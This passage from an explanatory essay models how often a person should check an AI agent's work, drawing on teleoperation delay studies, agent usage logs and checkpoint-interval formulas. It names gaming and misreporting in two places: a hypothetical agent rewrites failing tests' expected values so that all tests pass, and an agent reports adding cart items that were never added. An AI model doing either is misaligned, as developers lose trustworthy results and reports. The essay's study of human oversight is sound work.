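The operator waits out the delay after every move, so avoiding one move saves more time when the delay is longer. Suppose the operator on the 200 mm task can reduce her error from 20% to 10% by spending an extra second on each move. She then needs two moves instead of three, and the extra care adds two seconds. With a one-second delay, she avoids a wait of 1.2 seconds, so she finishes 0.8 seconds later. With a 3-second delay, she avoids a wait of 3.2 seconds and finishes 1.2 seconds sooner. With a 6-second delay, she finishes 4.2 seconds sooner.

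Better aim does not always save a wait. In the simple model, any error between 1.25% and about 11% of the distance requires two moves on this task, so an operator who practises until her error falls from 11% to 2% will finish no sooner. If her errors vary, though, she would need a third move less often. To finish in a single move, she has to land within 2.5 mm after travelling 200 mm, which few people could do reliably without seeing the gripper.

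The operator must also be able to correct the error that a long move leaves. Suppose a glass tube stands 5 mm beyond the mark. If she aims straight for the mark with a 10% error, she may go 20 mm too far and hit the tube. If she aims for a point 186 mm away instead, the gripper will move between about 167 and 205 mm, so even the longest move just misses the tube. She may then be up to 33 mm short of the mark, and a second move could leave an error of 3.3 mm, which is slightly too much. At worst she needs a third move and another 3.2 seconds, but she still waits far less than the 32 seconds she would wait if she moved 20 mm at a time.

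She can do this only because she knows roughly how large her errors are and where the tube is. If she didn't know what lay beyond the mark, shorter moves would have an advantage, because a 20 mm move with a 10% error overshoots by only 2 mm. The best move length therefore depends on what the arm might hit as well as on the number of waits.

### The cost of a damaging move

In the Sheridan–Ferrell equation, every mistake adds the same amount of time, because the operator sees it after one delay, makes one more move and waits again. This is reasonable when a hand slides over a table and stops in the wrong place, since the block hasn't moved and the hand is usually closer than before. But if the hand knocks the block onto the floor, another small correction won't help.

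The experimenters excluded such accidents from their completion times. Black's averages leave out his failed trials. McCandlish's computer program stopped, printed an error message and restarted the task if the subject pushed the block into the ground, let it land too fast or tipped it 90 degrees. It also printed an error if the fingers touched the ground or met through the block, which counted as crushing it. Outside the laboratory, no program restarts the task after an accident.

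This was a sensible choice for experiments on delay. If one student had dropped a peg and spent two minutes retrieving it, that would have hidden the effect of a 3.5-second wait. But the choice also means that the equation makes long moves look better than they are when a mistake can do lasting damage, and an AI agent's best step size depends heavily on such damage.

As a rough example, suppose an operator who covers the 200 mm in two moves knocks the block over in one attempt out of five, while an operator who moves 20 mm at a time never does. With a 3-second delay, waiting adds 6.4 seconds to each two-move attempt and 32 seconds to the ten-move attempt. If the block springs back into place by itself, repeating the failed attempts raises the two-move average to 8 seconds, still well below 32. But if somebody needs five minutes to set the block up again, that average rises to 83 seconds,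 and the operator who makes ten short moves finishes sooner on average.

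## Does the finding carry over to an agent that sees its own results?

Each quantity that determines an operator's waiting time has a counterpart when an agent needs approval.

| Delayed robot arm | Agent awaiting approval |
|---|---|
| Signal delay | Time until the person responds |
| Open-loop move | Run of actions between two checkpoints |
| Distance from the target | Departure from what the person wanted |
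| Tolerance | Departure the person will accept |

The first two rows match closely because every stop adds one wait in both cases. Stops are easier to count for an agent than for an arm, because a developer who makes an agent check in every ten actions can estimate the number of stops from the rough length of the task.

The last two rows match less well. Ferrell predicted the number of moves from the ratio of distance to tolerance. A gripper can be 20 mm from its mark, but there is no unit for how far a half-finished web application is from what the developer wanted, so nobody can work out that ratio for a software update. Each stop still adds waiting time when an agent does the work, but Ferrell's method can't predict how many stops the task needs.

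### Two hundred tests pass

An agent reads the output of its own actions and may correct many mistakes while the developer is away, so calling its run open-loop seems wrong.

The run is closed-loop towards the agent's environment (the files, programs and websites it works on) but open-loop towards the developer's intention. Suppose a developer asks an agent to get an online shop's tests passing. Three of the 200 tests fail because the program rounds the tax on each item, while the tests expect it to round the tax on the whole order. The agent changes the expected amounts in those three tests to match the program, and all 200 then pass. The developer would have refused this change because the shop's accountant requires rounding on the whole order, but the agent can't learn that by rerunning the tests.

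The developer could have prevented this mistake by writing "don't change the tests" in the request, but people often don't know which instructions they have left out. *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (Pu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested a side panel that lists an agent's decisions as it makes them. The panel helped people notice choices they had never specified and would otherwise have discovered only in the finished output.

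An agent can also stop and ask. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify why Claude Code stopped in a sample of 500,000 turns. In 35% of cases it stopped to offer a choice between approaches, and in 13% to clarify a vague or incomplete request. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. These questions give the agent feedback about the person's intention, but it has to wait for each answer. It must also recognise that it has something to ask, and it has no reason to stop if it believes it has fixed the tests.

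### Supervisory control

Engineers gave delayed robot arms a similar inner loop in the 1960s. Existing manipulators worked over short distances, so an operator could control them in real time. In *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, Ferrell and Sheridan (1967) considered machines that would do complicated work on the Moon and beyond on command from Earth. Their design had to handle the signal delay and surroundings the operator could not observe directly. Sheridan and Ferrell (1969) presented *Human Control of Remote Computer-Manipulators*, on the same subject, at an international conference on artificial intelligence.

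In *supervisory control*, a person sets goals and checks results while a machine uses feedback from its own sensors to make moment-to-moment adjustments. Brooks and Sheridan, in *Superman*, a 1979 report on a system for underwater work, trace the idea to Ferrell and Sheridan and compare it to the relationship between a supervisor and a subordinate. The person plans the work, teaches it to the computer, monitors and corrects the results, and otherwise trusts the computer to carry on. A computer at the remote site reads the arm's sensors and sends back only what the person needs to know. An operator can tell the arm to grasp a block, and the arm closes its fingers until its sensors detect contact, without waiting for a signal from Earth.

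A developer with a coding agent has much the same arrangement, with the agent in the place of the remote computer.

### McCandlish's automatic routines

Supervisory control should save time, because the operator no longer has to wait after every small movement. McCandlish tested this by adding three automatic routines to his simulated arm. The first gripped the block and lifted it. The second found the hole by touch. It set the block down, then repeatedly lifted it, moved it a little to the right and set it down again until it sank lower than it had the first time. The third lowered the block to the bottom of the hole and let go.

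The subjects started each routine with a switch. While a routine ran, the steering knobs had no effect, though the subjects could switch the routine off. At first they thought they would only have to press switches, but between routines they still had to judge distances and timing, though less precisely than before.

Two subjects, D.B. and K.C., used the routines with no delay and with a 12.8-second delay. The table compares their average results with and without the routines. The last column is a rough estimate from the Sheridan–Ferrell equation. It equals the extra time caused by the delay, divided by 13 seconds, which is one delay plus the operator's reaction time.

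| Subject and method | Commands with the delay | Seconds without a delay | Seconds with the delay | Implied waits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D.B., by hand | 30.3 | 90 | 210 | 9 |
| D.B., with routines | 20.5 | 140 | 207 | 5 |
| K.C., by hand | 24.2 | 91 | 230 | 11 |
| K.C., with routines | 16.4 | 129 | 286 | 12 |

With the delay, both subjects gave about a third fewer commands when they used the routines, but neither saved much time. D.B. seems to have avoided about four waits, but the routines were slow and added 49 seconds to his time even without a delay, which cancelled nearly all the time he had saved. K.C. seems to have waited as often as before. McCandlish observed that the operators still waited during the automatic parts, although the work was visibly less of a strain. They would have liked an occasional snapshot to assure them that the routine was working correctly and not wasting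 time.

Giving fewer commands therefore saves time only if the person also waits less often. If an agent can carry out twenty actions from one instruction but the developer makes it stop after each action, she types less but still waits twenty times.

The routines made the task feel easier, whether or not they made it faster. Once D.B. was used to them, he objected to doing the delayed task by hand again. He then did it in 210 seconds, 50 seconds faster than in an earlier session. K.C.'s results by hand come only from that earlier session, and K.C. might also have improved since, so the comparison is uncertain.

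Other systems did save time. *Supervisory control of remote manipulation: A preliminary evaluation* reports that supervisory control had shorter completion times than manual control and was preferred. Brooks and Sheridan found that even without a delay, supervisory control could improve performance over every kind of manual control they tried except a handle that let the operator feel the forces on the arm. In *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation*, they describe giving the machine the well-defined parts of a task and leaving the unpredictable parts to the operator. So McCandlish's disappointing times were probably due in part to his slow routines.

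### How long do agents run, and how long do people take?

McCandlish's longest delay was 12.8 seconds. We can compare this with coding agents using logs from *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026). The logs cover about 4,300 sessions from September 2025 to June 2026, in which 43 developers used Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A "request" here is one message from the developer and all the work the agent does in response.

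| | Median | Average | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions per request | 2 | 10.8 | 30 | 113 |
| Agent's time per request | 38 seconds | 4.3 minutes | 6.4 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Gap before the developer's next message | 1.4 minutes | 47 minutes | 21 minutes | 13.9 hours |

Most runs are short, which is consistent with Anthropic's median turn of about 45 seconds in Claude Code. The action counts are an upper limit on step size, because an agent may have stopped for permission partway through a request. Newer models may run longer than the ones in these logs.

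People tend to let an agent run longer as they gain experience. According to Anthropic, people who have used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share is more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. They seem to stop approving each action and instead intervene when something looks wrong, much as Brooks and Sheridan's supervisor does.

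There is little good data on how quickly people answer an agent's requests for approval. The best figures available are the gaps that Zhu and colleagues measured, but those gaps follow the delivery of finished work rather than a request for approval. In that time a developer may read the work, test it, take a break and think of something else to ask for. The developers were also members of the research project, so they may not be typical.

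The logs contain two weaker clues about approval. Claude Code has a tool for asking the user a question, and calls to it can take minutes. Codex records how long each action took from start to finish and how long the command itself ran, and the difference includes any wait for approval. That difference was 0.24 seconds or less for 90% of actions, which is too short for anyone to read and approve a command, so most actions ran without a person's approval. At the 99th percentile it was 10 seconds. Zhu and colleagues suspect that approvals account for some of these longer gaps, but they can't separate approvals from software delays.

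People who are already watching respond quickly. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports times for CowPilot, a system in which a person watches an agent use a website and can step in. On standard tasks, the agent worked for an average of 93 seconds and the person's interventions took 24 seconds. But participants had to watch the whole time, and when asked whether they had finished faster than they would have alone, they gave an average rating in the middle of the scale.

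### Waits of irregular length

A signal to the Moon takes about the same time on every trip, but a person may answer in ten seconds or the next morning. The average gap in the logs is more than 30 times the median because a few gaps last all night. Three stops therefore add about 4 minutes if estimated from the median gap, and 2 hours and 20 minutes if estimated from the average.

A better figure for daytime work lies between the two. Zhu and colleagues also give the total time per session with every gap capped at one hour. Those totals imply an average gap of about 7 minutes, close to the five-minute wait assumed earlier for the 60-action task.

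Frequent stops also make the agent more likely to get stuck for a long time. About one gap in 100 lasted more than 13.9 hours. If the waits for approval were like these gaps and independent of each other, a task with three stops would have a 3% chance of at least one wait that long, and a task with 60 stops would have a 45% chance. The 45% figure is probably too high, since someone who has agreed to approve 60 commands is likely to stay at her desk. But she has to stay there, or the agent may ask for approval just after she leaves.

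The number of corrections may also change when the delay is very long. When McCandlish's subjects worked by hand and the delay rose from zero to 12.8 seconds, two of the three went from about 20 commands to more than 30, and the third barely changed. McCandlish suspected that irritation had made them perform worse. A developer who returns after an hour may instead have trouble remembering what she asked for.

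### Judging someone else's move

The operator of a robot arm decides where it moves, so she already knows what she was aiming for when the picture arrives. In the Sheridan–Ferrell equation, her reaction time is 0.2 seconds. A person who approves an agent's work must first find out what the agent was trying to do, which takes much longer than 0.2 seconds and longer still when there is more to read.

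The agent's running account of its work doesn't always help. Pu and colleagues interviewed 12 people who used agents daily, and most described these accounts as illegible. One participant without a technical background said, "I basically trust it." An approval request can also show too little. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most production systems request approval for single commands or calls. A person who sees only a command to delete a folder may not know why the agent would delete it.

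The person's answer may also contain less information than the operator's next move. An operator who sees the gripper 20 mm too far left can move it 20 mm to the right. Some agents offer only "allow" and "deny", and a refusal alone doesn't tell the agent what was wrong with its proposal, so it may need several more attempts, each with its own wait. Other systems, such as the coding agent Devin, let the person comment on a plan during review, so the agent can aim its next run at the error, more as an operator would.

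### Leaving while the agent works

Black's students had to hold the handle still during every wait, whereas a developer waiting on an agent can answer email or go home. The task takes just as long, but she doesn't lose all of that time.

Whether a long wait matters therefore depends on who needs the result and when. If nobody needs a report until Monday, a two-hour wait for approval on Friday does no harm. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) examined 20 deployed systems in detail, and only five had to respond in real time. Seven involved human review with relaxed timing, five ran in the background, and three mixed these patterns.

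Each checkpoint still takes the person's attention. Eleven of the 12 people whom Pu and colleagues interviewed switched to other work while an agent ran, and seven mentioned their phones or social media. They found it hard to know what to start, because the agent might finish "within five seconds, or like an hour", as one said. They often spent longer on the other work than they had intended. Ten also said they often stayed to watch, which felt like a waste of time, though it sometimes helped, as when one of them saw an agent looking in the wrong folder and stopped it.

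Very short steps are the hardest on a person's attention, because the person can neither do anything else nor make real progress. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Even so, 22.4% of the practitioners surveyed refused blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time.

### Errors that spread

If an operator puts a block down 5 mm too far left, it is still 5 mm off when the picture arrives, but an agent's error can grow before anyone checks, as in the earlier example of the wrong configuration file. The agent's own tests may not reveal the error. Suppose the agent assumes that the prices in a shop's database include tax, when they don't, and then builds an invoice page, a refund form and a monthly report on that assumption. The tests it writes for all three pass because they contain the same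 mistake.

Some errors don't spread like this. If the agent misspells a heading in the user manual, nothing else depends on it, so the repair takes a few seconds whenever someone notices. A late check adds more repair time when more later actions rely on the faulty one. In a task where each action builds on the last, long runs are riskier for an agent than for an arm, because the repair can take as long as the original run.

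The agent's own feedback, by contrast, reduces the need for frequent checkpoints, because the agent can find and fix a failed installation or a misspelled command without help. The error rate that matters for choosing the step size is the rate of mistakes the agent won't find by itself, such as the tax assumption. Counting every failed command in its log would overstate the value of frequent checkpoints.

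## What step size gives the shortest expected completion time?

Long runs reduce waiting, but they put more work at risk from mistakes the agent won't notice by itself. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this tradeoff. The paper measures computing in model calls, but the formula works equally well for time if we measure everything in actions. With 10-second actions, a five-minute wait counts as 30 actions.

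Suppose a task needs $n$ actions and the agent stops for a check after every $k$ of them. Each check takes as long as $c$ actions, and each action goes wrong with probability $e$. If anything in a run is wrong, the agent returns to the last approved state and does the whole run again. The expected completion time, measured in actions, is then

$$T(k) = \frac{n}{k}\,(k + c)\,(1-e)^{-k}.$$

The first factor is the number of runs in the task. The second is the time for one attempt at a run, which consists of $k$ actions and a check. The third is the average number of attempts per run. A run passes only if all $k$ actions are right, which has probability $(1-e)^k$, so the average number of attempts is the reciprocal, $1/(1-e)^k$. If the agent never makes a mistake, the third factor is 1 and the total is just the time for the work and the waits, as in the earlier calculation without errors.

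With an error rate of 1% and a step size of 42, an attempt passes 66% of the time, so the agent needs about 1.5 attempts. With a five-minute wait, each attempt takes as long as 72 actions, 42 of work and 30 of waiting. Getting 42 correct actions therefore takes as long as about 110 actions, or 2.6 for each correct one. The table gives the same calculation for other step sizes.

| Step size | Chance that a run passes | Time per useful action (in actions) |
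|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 31.3 |
| 10 | 90% | 4.4 |
| 20 | 82% | 3.1 |
| 42 | 66% | 2.6 |
| 60 | 55% | 2.7 |
| 100 | 37% | 3.6 |
| 200 | 13% | 8.6 |

These figures are calculated from the formula and assume a 1% error rate. With a step size of 1, the agent spends nearly all its time waiting. With a step size of 200, it needs more than seven attempts on average to complete a run without an error. Zhou and colleagues found the same U-shaped curve in simulations, with long completion times at both very small and very large step sizes.

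Any step size from 30 to 60 gives an expected completion time within 5% of the shortest, so a developer doesn't need to know the error rate exactly. If she chooses 42 because she believes the rate is 1% and it is really 2%, the task takes about 10% longer than it would with the best step size. If the rate is really 0.5%, it takes about 5% longer.

### Sixty actions, with mistakes

The earlier task, with 60 actions and five-minute waits, was fastest with a single check at the end because the agent never made a mistake. The next table accounts for mistakes and gives all times in minutes.

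| Step size | No errors | 1% error rate | 5% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 310 | 313 | 326 |
| 5 | 70 | 74 | 90 |
| 10 | 40 | 44 | 67 |
| 20 | 25 | 31 | 70 |
| 30 | 20 | 27 | 93 |
| 60 | 15 | 27 | 326 |

At a 1% error rate, two runs of 30 actions take about as long as one run of 60. At 5%, a run of 60 passes less than one time in twenty, so the agent needs about 22 attempts on average. Checking once at the end therefore takes nearly five and a half hours, almost exactly as long as approving every action. Four runs of 15 would take 65 minutes.

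### Where the minimum lies

To find the best step size for any wait, it helps to take the logarithm of the time per useful action, which is

$$\log\!\left(1 + \frac{c}{k}\right) + bk, \qquad b = -\log(1-e).$$

For small error rates, $b$ is almost the same as $e$. At 1% it is 0.01005. When $k$ grows by one action, the first term falls by about $c/(k(k+c))$, because each wait now covers more work. The second term rises by $b$, because the run is more likely to fail. The time is shortest where the two changes cancel, so that $k(k+c) = c/b$. Solving this for $k$ gives Zhao and colleagues' result:

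$$k^* = \frac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{c^2 + \frac{4c}{b}} - c\right).$$

This is rarely a whole number, but the best whole number is always the one just below or just above it. The table shows the best step sizes for 10-second actions.

| Error rate | 10-second check | Five-minute check | One-hour check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4 | 13 | 19 |
| 1% | 9 or 10 | 42 | 81 |
| 0.1% | 31 | 159 | 446 |

At a 1% error rate, increasing the wait from 10 seconds to five minutes, or 30-fold, makes the best step size only about four times as large. Improving reliability also has a less than proportional effect. If the error rate falls to 0.1%, the best step size for a five-minute wait rises from 42 actions to 159, slightly less than four times as many.

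The best step size also depends on the agent's speed, because $c$ is the wait divided by the time per action. If the agent takes 5 seconds per action instead of 10, a five-minute wait lasts as long as 60 actions instead of 30, and the best step size rises from 42 to 53.

People's response times vary, but as long as the wait doesn't depend on how the run went, the expected completion time depends only on the average wait, so $c$ should be the average rather than the median. The difference is large for the gaps that Zhu and colleagues logged between an agent's finished work and the developer's next message. With 10-second actions and a 1% error rate, the median gap of 1.4 minutes gives a step size of 25, while the full average of 47 minutes gives a step size of 78. The capped average of about 7 minutes, which is probably the most sensible of the three for someone at work, gives a step size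 of 47.

### Saving a long computation

When errors are rare and checks are cheap, the best $k$ is much larger than $c$. Then $k(k+c)$ is close to $k^2$, and the best step size is roughly

$$k^* \approx \sqrt{\frac{c}{e}}.$$

At a 1% error rate, this gives 10 actions for a 10-second check, close to the exact 9.5. For a five-minute check it gives 55 instead of 42, but the task takes only 3% longer because the completion-time curve is so flat there. For a one-hour check it gives 190 instead of 81, and the task takes 59% longer than necessary. Zhao and colleagues advise using the exact formula unless both $e$ and $ce$ are small, and $ce$ is 3.6 for a one-hour check.

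Computer engineers have used a similar square-root formula since 1974, when Young, in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, asked how often a long computation should save its state. Saving takes time, but when the machine fails, it loses all the work since the last save. Young found that the best interval is the square root of twice the product of the saving time and the average time between failures. He applied this to an IBM 360/50 on which a save took 15 seconds and failures came 14.72 hours apart on average, and got an interval of about 21 minutes.

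*A survey on checkpointing strategies*, by Bautista-Gomez, Benoit and colleagues, gives a simple derivation. If each save takes time $C$ and comes after every $W$ of work, saving adds $C/W$ to the time for each unit of work. If failures come every $\mu$ on average and typically strike halfway through an interval, redoing the lost work adds $W/(2\mu)$. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives $W = \sqrt{2\mu C}$. Engineers call this the Young/Daly formula, after Young and John Daly, who later refined Young's result.

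The agent's square root has no factor of 2 because people discover an agent's error later than a crash. A machine that crashes stops immediately, so it loses half an interval of work on average. An agent that has misunderstood the developer keeps working until the end of the run, and the whole run must then be discarded.

A computer can also make an error without stopping, as when a bit flips in memory and corrupts a result. Engineers call this a silent error. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) works out how to combine saves with checks for such errors. Saving alone isn't enough, because someone who finds a corrupted result may not know which saved copy was the last good one. A developer with forty unreviewed versions of a project has the same problem. If the computer checks its work before every save, the last save is always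 good. To get the best interval, multiply the average time between errors by the combined time for a check and a save, then take the square root, with no factor of 2. Zhao and colleagues describe their law as a version of this formula for separate actions.

*Assessing general-purpose algorithms to cope with fail-stop and silent errors* (Benoit, Cavelan and colleagues, 2014) extends the rule to machines that have both silent errors and crashes, which stop a program immediately. In its formula, each silent error counts twice as much as a crash. At the same error rate, a program can therefore work about 1.4 times as long between saves if all its errors are crashes than if they are all silent.

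### Why not simply run longer when the wait is long?

Without errors, a longer wait was always a reason for a longer run. With errors, this holds only up to a point. The condition for the minimum can be rearranged as

$$k^* = \frac{1}{b}\cdot\frac{c}{k^* + c}.$$

The fraction on the right is the share of each attempt spent waiting. It is 42% for a five-minute check and 82% for a one-hour check, and it is always below 100%. The best step size is therefore always below $1/b$, which is 99.5 at a 1% error rate, almost the same as the average distance between errors of 100 actions. Even if the developer takes a whole day to answer, the best step size is only 98.

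Suppose the wait is so long that the agent's own time hardly matters. The developer then wants as few checks as possible, including checks on failed runs. For a task of 1,000 actions, runs of 50 need 33 checks on average and runs of 100 need 27. Runs of 200 need 37 because each of the five runs takes more than seven attempts on average.

Daly's *A higher order estimate of the optimum checkpoint interval for restart dumps* (2006) found a similar limit for computers. With a five-minute save and a failure every 24 hours, his refined rule gives an interval of 117 minutes, close to the 120 from Young's rule. With a failure every 15 minutes, it gives 9.1 minutes, compared with 12.2 from Young's rule. Once a save takes at least twice the average time between failures, Daly's recommended interval stops growing and equals that average.

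The ceiling for an agent depends on throwing away the whole run. Suppose instead that the developer can find the first wrong action, and the agent can keep everything before it. An attempt then gains some ground even when it contains an error. On average, a run of $k$ actions yields

$$\frac{(1-e)\left(1-(1-e)^k\right)}{e}$$

good actions before the first mistake. Dividing the time for an attempt, $k + c$, by this number gives the time per useful action. At a 1% error rate, the best step size is then 68 for a five-minute check and 186 for a one-hour check, so the ceiling of 100 no longer applies.

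Keeping the actions before the first mistake also saves a lot of time. With a one-hour check, the time per useful action falls from 12.3 to 6.5. But an even longer run adds little, since an agent that errs once in 100 actions completes only 99 good ones on average before its first mistake. The developer also has to find that mistake, which may take longer than noticing that something is wrong.

### Waiting and reading

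So far, each check has added only a fixed wait. Reading the work also takes time, which grows with the length of the run.

Suppose there were no wait, and the reviewer took twice as long to read each action as the agent took to carry it out. She would read the same amount whether she checked after every action or at the end. Longer runs would therefore save no time and would put more work at risk, so the best step size would be 1. At a 1% error rate, each useful action would take as long as 3.0 actions with a step size of 1 and 4.6 with a step size of 42.

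Most checks have both parts. If the fixed part costs $v$ actions and reading costs $r$ for each action reviewed, Zhao and colleagues show that the earlier formula for $k^*$ still works, with

$$c = \frac{v}{1+r}.$$

This is because each action now has to be both done and read, which takes $1 + r$, so the wait equals fewer of these longer units. With a five-minute wait, $v$ is 30. If reading an action takes twice as long as doing it ($r = 2$), the effective $c$ is 10 and the best step size falls from 42 to 27.

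The fixed time per check is only the part that would remain if the agent had taken a single action, and it is easy to overestimate by timing the whole check. A developer who reviews runs of 42 actions would find that a check takes 19 minutes, 5 of waiting and 14 of reading. If she treated all 19 minutes as fixed, the formula would give her a step size of 64, and her task would take 22% longer than with a step size of 27.

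### Tests on GPT-6 Astra

Zhao and colleagues tested the formula with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They gave it chains of 16 arithmetic steps. In each step, the model multiplied a number by a constant, added another constant and kept the last 16 digits. Each step started from the previous answer, so a mistake made every later answer wrong. The model got 4.9% of steps wrong in calibration runs, and the researchers used this rate to predict results on new chains.

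A program checked the work at the end of each run and sent the model back to the last correct number if it found a mistake. The researchers were free to choose how many model calls a check counted as, and they tried 1, 4 and 16. The step sizes that needed the fewest total calls, including checks, were 4, 8 and 16 respectively, exactly as predicted. The average number of attempts per run was also close to the prediction.

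| Step size | Predicted attempts per run | Measured attempts per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.051 | 1.049 |
| 4 | 1.222 | 1.208 |
| 16 | 2.230 | 2.083 |

The match at the highest price is weaker evidence than it seems. The formula puts the best step size there at 11.6, which doesn't divide 16 evenly. Among the lengths that do, it predicts about 72 model calls for runs of 8 and 71 for runs of 16, so it could easily have favored runs of 8. The attempts are better evidence because they test the formula's third factor directly. The chains were too short to test the ceiling, which is about 20 steps at this error rate.

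In a second test, the researchers compared several ways of making the model reliable, including having it answer repeatedly and vote, and having it check each step. They looked for the method that used the least computation while getting at least 90% of chains right. Using a rule fixed in advance, they selected checking every four steps and rolling back after an error. Of the methods that met the target on 100 new chains, this one did use the least computation. It failed on one chain and used the equivalent of 25.2 model calls per chain, as forecast. In a separate set of 100 chains, the model got 51 right without any checks.

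In both tests, the checker was a program that could work out the right answer by combining the constants, so it never had to judge whether a result was what somebody wanted. The tests support the arithmetic of failed and repeated runs, but they provide no evidence about how long a person takes to check an agent's work or how many mistakes they catch.

### Adding a cheap automatic check

An agent can also run an automatic check after each action and save the slower check for the end of a run. Zhao and colleagues work out an example with a 5% error rate. The automatic check takes a fifth as long as an action, lets through 1% of wrong actions and rejects 5% of right ones. The final check takes as long as two actions and is perfect. Without the automatic check, the best step size is about 5, and each useful action takes 1.81 times as long as a single action on average. With it, a step size of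 51 reduces that to 1.41 times.

The automatic check saves much more time when the final check is a five-minute wait for a person. It reduces the rate of undetected errors from 5% to about 0.06%, so the same formula gives a step size of 191 instead of 13, and each useful action takes the time of 1.7 actions instead of 6.4.

That is probably too optimistic for misunderstandings. A second model may rely on the same mistaken assumption as the agent, as the agent's own tests did in the earlier tax example. An automatic check that catches 99% of broken commands may catch hardly any misunderstandings, and the developer's review matters most for these mistakes.

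### Mistakes that come back

The formula treats errors as independent, so a failed attempt at an action does not make the next attempt more likely to fail. GPT-6 Astra's errors were not quite independent, since some points in the arithmetic chains produced wrong answers much more often than others.

Some variation in the error rate does little harm. Zhao and colleagues prove that if the error rate always stays between two limits, whatever has happened before, the expected time lies between the formula's results for those limits. With a five-minute wait, a step size of 42 and an error rate that varies between 0.5% and 2%, the expected time per useful action is between 2.1 and 4.0 times as long as a single action takes.

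The limits must also hold after a rollback, and for an agent they may well not. An agent that misread the request may misread it in the same way again, especially if the developer only clicks "deny". If she explains what was wrong, the second attempt may be much safer than the first, and the formula would overestimate the completion time.

Young noted that computer failures also often come in bunches, because people believe they have repaired the cause when they haven't. Bautista-Gomez and colleagues describe systems that use one interval in normal operation and another when failures are frequent. A developer could similarly shorten the agent's runs after a rejection and lengthen them again after a few approvals.

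The formula also assumes that checks are perfect, but a tired developer may approve a run that contains a mistake. The agent then builds on that mistake, and returning to the last approved state no longer removes it.

Finally, the formula applies only if the agent can undo everything it did. It counts a failed run of 42 actions as seven minutes of lost work plus another five-minute wait. It leaves out harm that a rerun can't reverse, such as emailing the wrong invoice to 3,000 customers.

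## What happened when people checked agents at calculated intervals?

A program did all the checking in the GPT-6 Astra tests, but Zhou and colleagues had people do it. They watched how people supervise agents and built a scheduling model from what they saw. Then they timed 48 people who checked an agent's work either once at the end or at points calculated with the model.

The research started with eight people using three commercial agents. The tasks included planning a trip, filling an online cart with pizza ingredients for under $20, copying invoices into a spreadsheet, editing a photograph and playing *Overcooked*, a cooking video game. Participants checked every action in the first task and only the finished result in the other four, thinking aloud as they went.

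The agents made plenty of mistakes. One reported adding items to the cart, but they weren't there at the end. Participants usually confirmed whether the result was right and, if it wasn't, read the history from the beginning to find the first mistake. Then they told the agent what to fix and waited while it redid that action and everything after it. Zhou and colleagues call this cycle Confirmation–Diagnosis–Correction–Redo.

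Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. Some agents let the user take over at any time, but six participants said this left them unsure when to look. Participants didn't want to check every action either, and one said, "I'd rather do it myself." So they asked for something in between, although the study had shown them only the two extremes.

### Choosing the next check

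The model takes four inputs: the probability that each action is correct if all earlier ones were, the time to confirm the work at a checkpoint, the time to inspect one action while looking for a mistake, and the time to redo one action. Unlike Zhao and colleagues' formula, which discards the whole run after an error, this model keeps the actions before the first mistake. It also allows some actions to be riskier than others.

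Suppose the user has verified everything up to action $i$, and the next check comes after action $j$. If all the new work is right, she accepts it and continues from $j$. If action $m$ is the first mistake, she inspects $m-i$ actions to find it, the agent redoes the $j-m+1$ actions from there to the checkpoint, and she has verified the work up to action $m-1$. With the same times for every action, the expected time to finish is

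$$T(i,j) = C + P_{ij}\,V(j) + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} Q_{im}\,\bigl[(m-i)D + (j-m+1)R + V(m-1)\bigr].$$

Here $C$, $D$ and $R$ are the times to confirm, inspect and redo. $P_{ij}$ is the probability that every action from $i+1$ to $j$ is right, and $Q_{im}$ is the probability that action $m$ is the first mistake. $V(i)$ is the smallest value of $T(i,j)$ over all possible next checks, so using it means assuming the user makes the best choice from then on.

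The equation leaves out the agent's first attempt at each action, which takes the same time under every schedule. It also leaves out the time the user spends explaining corrections, because the expected number of corrections doesn't depend on the schedule either.

A computer solves the problem backwards. After the last action and its final check, the remaining time is zero, so $V(N)=0$. It works out the best plan with one action left, uses that answer to find the best plan with two left, and so on back to the start. If the user later finds a mistake, the agent can look up the best next check from the last point she verified.

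### The last two actions

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the method with five actions. The last two each succeed 85% of the time. Confirming, inspecting and redoing each take one unit of time.

With only action 5 left, the user makes one check. There is a 15% chance that she must then inspect the action, have the agent redo it and face the same situation again. This gives $V(4) = 1 + 0.15\,(1+1+V(4))$, so $V(4) \approx 1.53$.

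Now suppose she has verified action 3 and has to choose between checking after action 4 and waiting until action 5. If she waits, there is a 15% chance that action 4 is wrong, which costs one inspection and two redone actions. There is a 12.75% chance that action 4 is right and action 5 is wrong, which costs two inspections and one redone action. The expected time is therefore

$$T(3,5) = 1 + 0.15\,\bigl(3 + T(3,5)\bigr) + 0.1275\,(3 + 1.53) = 2.39.$$

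If she checks after each action instead, the expected time is 3.06. The table shows where the difference comes from.

| Expected number | Check after 5 only | Check after 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted checks | 1 | 2 |
| Rejected checks | 0.353 | 0.353 |
| Inspections | 0.503 | 0.353 |
| Redone actions | 0.529 | 0.353 |
| Total time | 2.385 | 3.059 |

The number of rejected checks is the same because each one uncovers a single mistake, and the agent makes the same number of mistakes to be corrected either way. The extra checkpoint therefore adds one accepted check and saves a little inspecting and redoing. It would pay only if redoing an action took nearly five times as long as confirming one. (If the user checks after action 4, finds a mistake and then switches to the better plan, the total falls slightly, to 2.96.)

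The paper's example also follows the check after action 3 with one after action 5, but its schedule differs from the printed equation at action 2. There, the example has the user check next after action 3. The equation gives 3.67 for that choice and 3.22 for waiting until action 5. Either the example contains a mistake or the program behind it differs from the equation.

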